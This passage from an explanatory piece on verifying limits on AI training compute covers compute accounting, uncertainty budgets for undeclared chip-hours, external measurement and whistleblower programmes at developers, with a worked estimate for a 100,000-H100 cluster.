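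The budget does help inside known data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which an operator lists everything its chips did, lets reviewers verify the list, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This works only if the unexplained compute is below the limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If reviewers can account for 95% of that, the remaining 6 × 10^25 FLOP is six times the limit in the worked declaration. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by accounting alone, they would have to explain more than 99% of the cluster's work.

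Baker and colleagues recommend measurements from outside the chips mainly for regimes in which a small undeclared share is not a major concern. Good uncertainty budgets reduce the amount of compute left unaccounted for and help reviewers identify which gaps honest error can explain. For example, if the developer has good logs, honest error can't explain a 20% gap between two independent counts.

Employees can notice problems that the meters miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes close to ready, though their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are to the company. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting employees read some of their employer's claims in confidence. An engineer who sees the declaration might recognise that the utilization figure differs from the one the team measured, or that a run is missing.
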